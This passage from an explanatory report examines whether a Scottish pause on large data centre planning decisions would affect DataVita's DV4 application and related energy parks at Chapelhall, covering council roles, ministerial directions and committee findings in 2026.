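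The council is in an awkward position because it has publicly welcomed the project and also has to judge it. This is common for Scottish councils, and supporting investment in general doesn't stop councillors from deciding an application fairly, but they have to base the decision on planning grounds. Jobs and economic benefits can count. DV4's £75 million community fund normally would not, because a developer isn't supposed to buy permission with payments unrelated to a building's effects.

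Europark shows that the council is willing to defend the green belt near Airdrie. But the council approved DV3, which was on former industrial land, and decided that DV4 didn't need an environmental impact assessment. Its support for the zone makes approval of DV4 more likely than not, but the decision may no longer depend only on the council.

### The proposed Scottish pause

APRS and the Environmental Rights Centre for Scotland asked ministers to pause all data centre applications in December 2025, a month before the Lanarkshire announcement. The governing Scottish National Party backed a pause in a motion the following summer. The vote did not change planning law, but CMS warned that a pause could delay projects still without planning permission.

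On 17 August 2026 ministers ordered councils to tell them about any application for a data centre of more than 50 MW within seven days of validating it. The chief planner's letter to councils (Simpson 2026, *Planning*) extends this to applications that councils are already considering. The 50 MW threshold applies to all the electrical power available to a data centre, including power for cooling, so DataVita couldn't bring DV4 below it by counting only the power for its computers.

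Scotland's new planning direction on data centres gives ministers early warning and a chance to call in an application. It is not a moratorium and does not automatically transfer decisions to them, the planning lawyer Stewart writes in *Scotland’s new data centre planning direction* (2026).

In September, members of the Scottish Parliament voted down a Scottish Greens motion for a complete moratorium. Ministers announced the new rule on EIAs and promised national guidance on large data centres. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Scotland promises greater scrutiny of hyperscale data center applications* that nobody would decide on applications until the guidance was ready. Arthur expected the guidance by the end of the year, while Woollacott expected it early in 2027.

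This pause may not be binding. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland quotes the government as supporting the principle that "no decisions on planning or consenting" should come before the guidance. But the group could find no mechanism for stopping a council from deciding, and said the pause appeared to rely on voluntary agreements between councils and developers. It gave the example of a proposed data centre at Larbert, near Falkirk, on which a decision was due on 4 October.

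Ministers could make a pause on data centres firmer by adopting a policy like the one they have for new coal mines and fracking. According to Rehfisch and colleagues, the Scottish Government has never technically banned either, but has a policy of "no support" for them. A council that wants to approve such a project has to tell ministers first, so that they can call in the application and refuse it. Ministers do not appear to have adopted a similar policy for data centres.

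By late November, ministers were talking more about winning public support than about stopping development. Goodlad told a conference on 24 November that "we need to take the public with us on AI" (O'Sullivan, 2026). In early December, the economy secretary, Stephen Flynn, urged Scotland to "recognise the opportunity" in hyperscale data centres. The Scottish Greens quoted his remark in *SNP must must put people before profit in hyperscale data centre guidance* (2026) and complained that ministers had refused to hold a full consultation on the guidance. Ministers were due to make a statement on a National Data Centre Framework on 8 December.

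The Scottish Parliament's Climate Action Committee sent ministers its first findings after six evidence sessions. Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres*, published on 2 December, reports witnesses' complaints that some developers don't say what their data centres are for and might not operate them. The first concern applies to DV4, which has no announced tenant. The second is weaker at Chapelhall, because DataVita already runs DV1 and says it will run its new buildings itself. The committee plans more work in early 2027.

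### Would a pause catch DV4 or the energy parks?

| Part of the project | Planning position in early December 2026 | Effect of a pause on large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| DV1 expansion and DV3 | Both have permission | None |
| DV4 | Application for permission in principle, undecided | Would delay the decision |
| South Langridge Farm | Notice only | Would delay a decision if HFD applied |
| Energy parks | No application announced | None directly |

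The pause is meant for projects like DV4, which is well over 50 MW and has no permission. The council could probably still legally decide on it, unless ministers called it in. But approving DV4 just before the guidance came out would be risky, because opponents could challenge the decision in court, especially if DV4 turned out to need an EIA.

DataVita could appeal instead of waiting, as a developer normally can if the council hasn't made a decision within four months. The appeal would go to a reporter, but ministers could recall it and wait for their own guidance. DataVita would gain little by appealing if the guidance was only a few weeks away. A pause of that length would hardly affect its hope of opening DV4 in 2029, but having to prepare an EIA could.

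The pause applies only to data centres, but the guidance could still affect the energy parks. If ministers required a "green" data centre to have new renewable generation of its own, DataVita would have a much stronger reason to build the energy parks soon. If ministers accepted certificates from existing wind farms, DataVita could get permission for data centres without building the parks.
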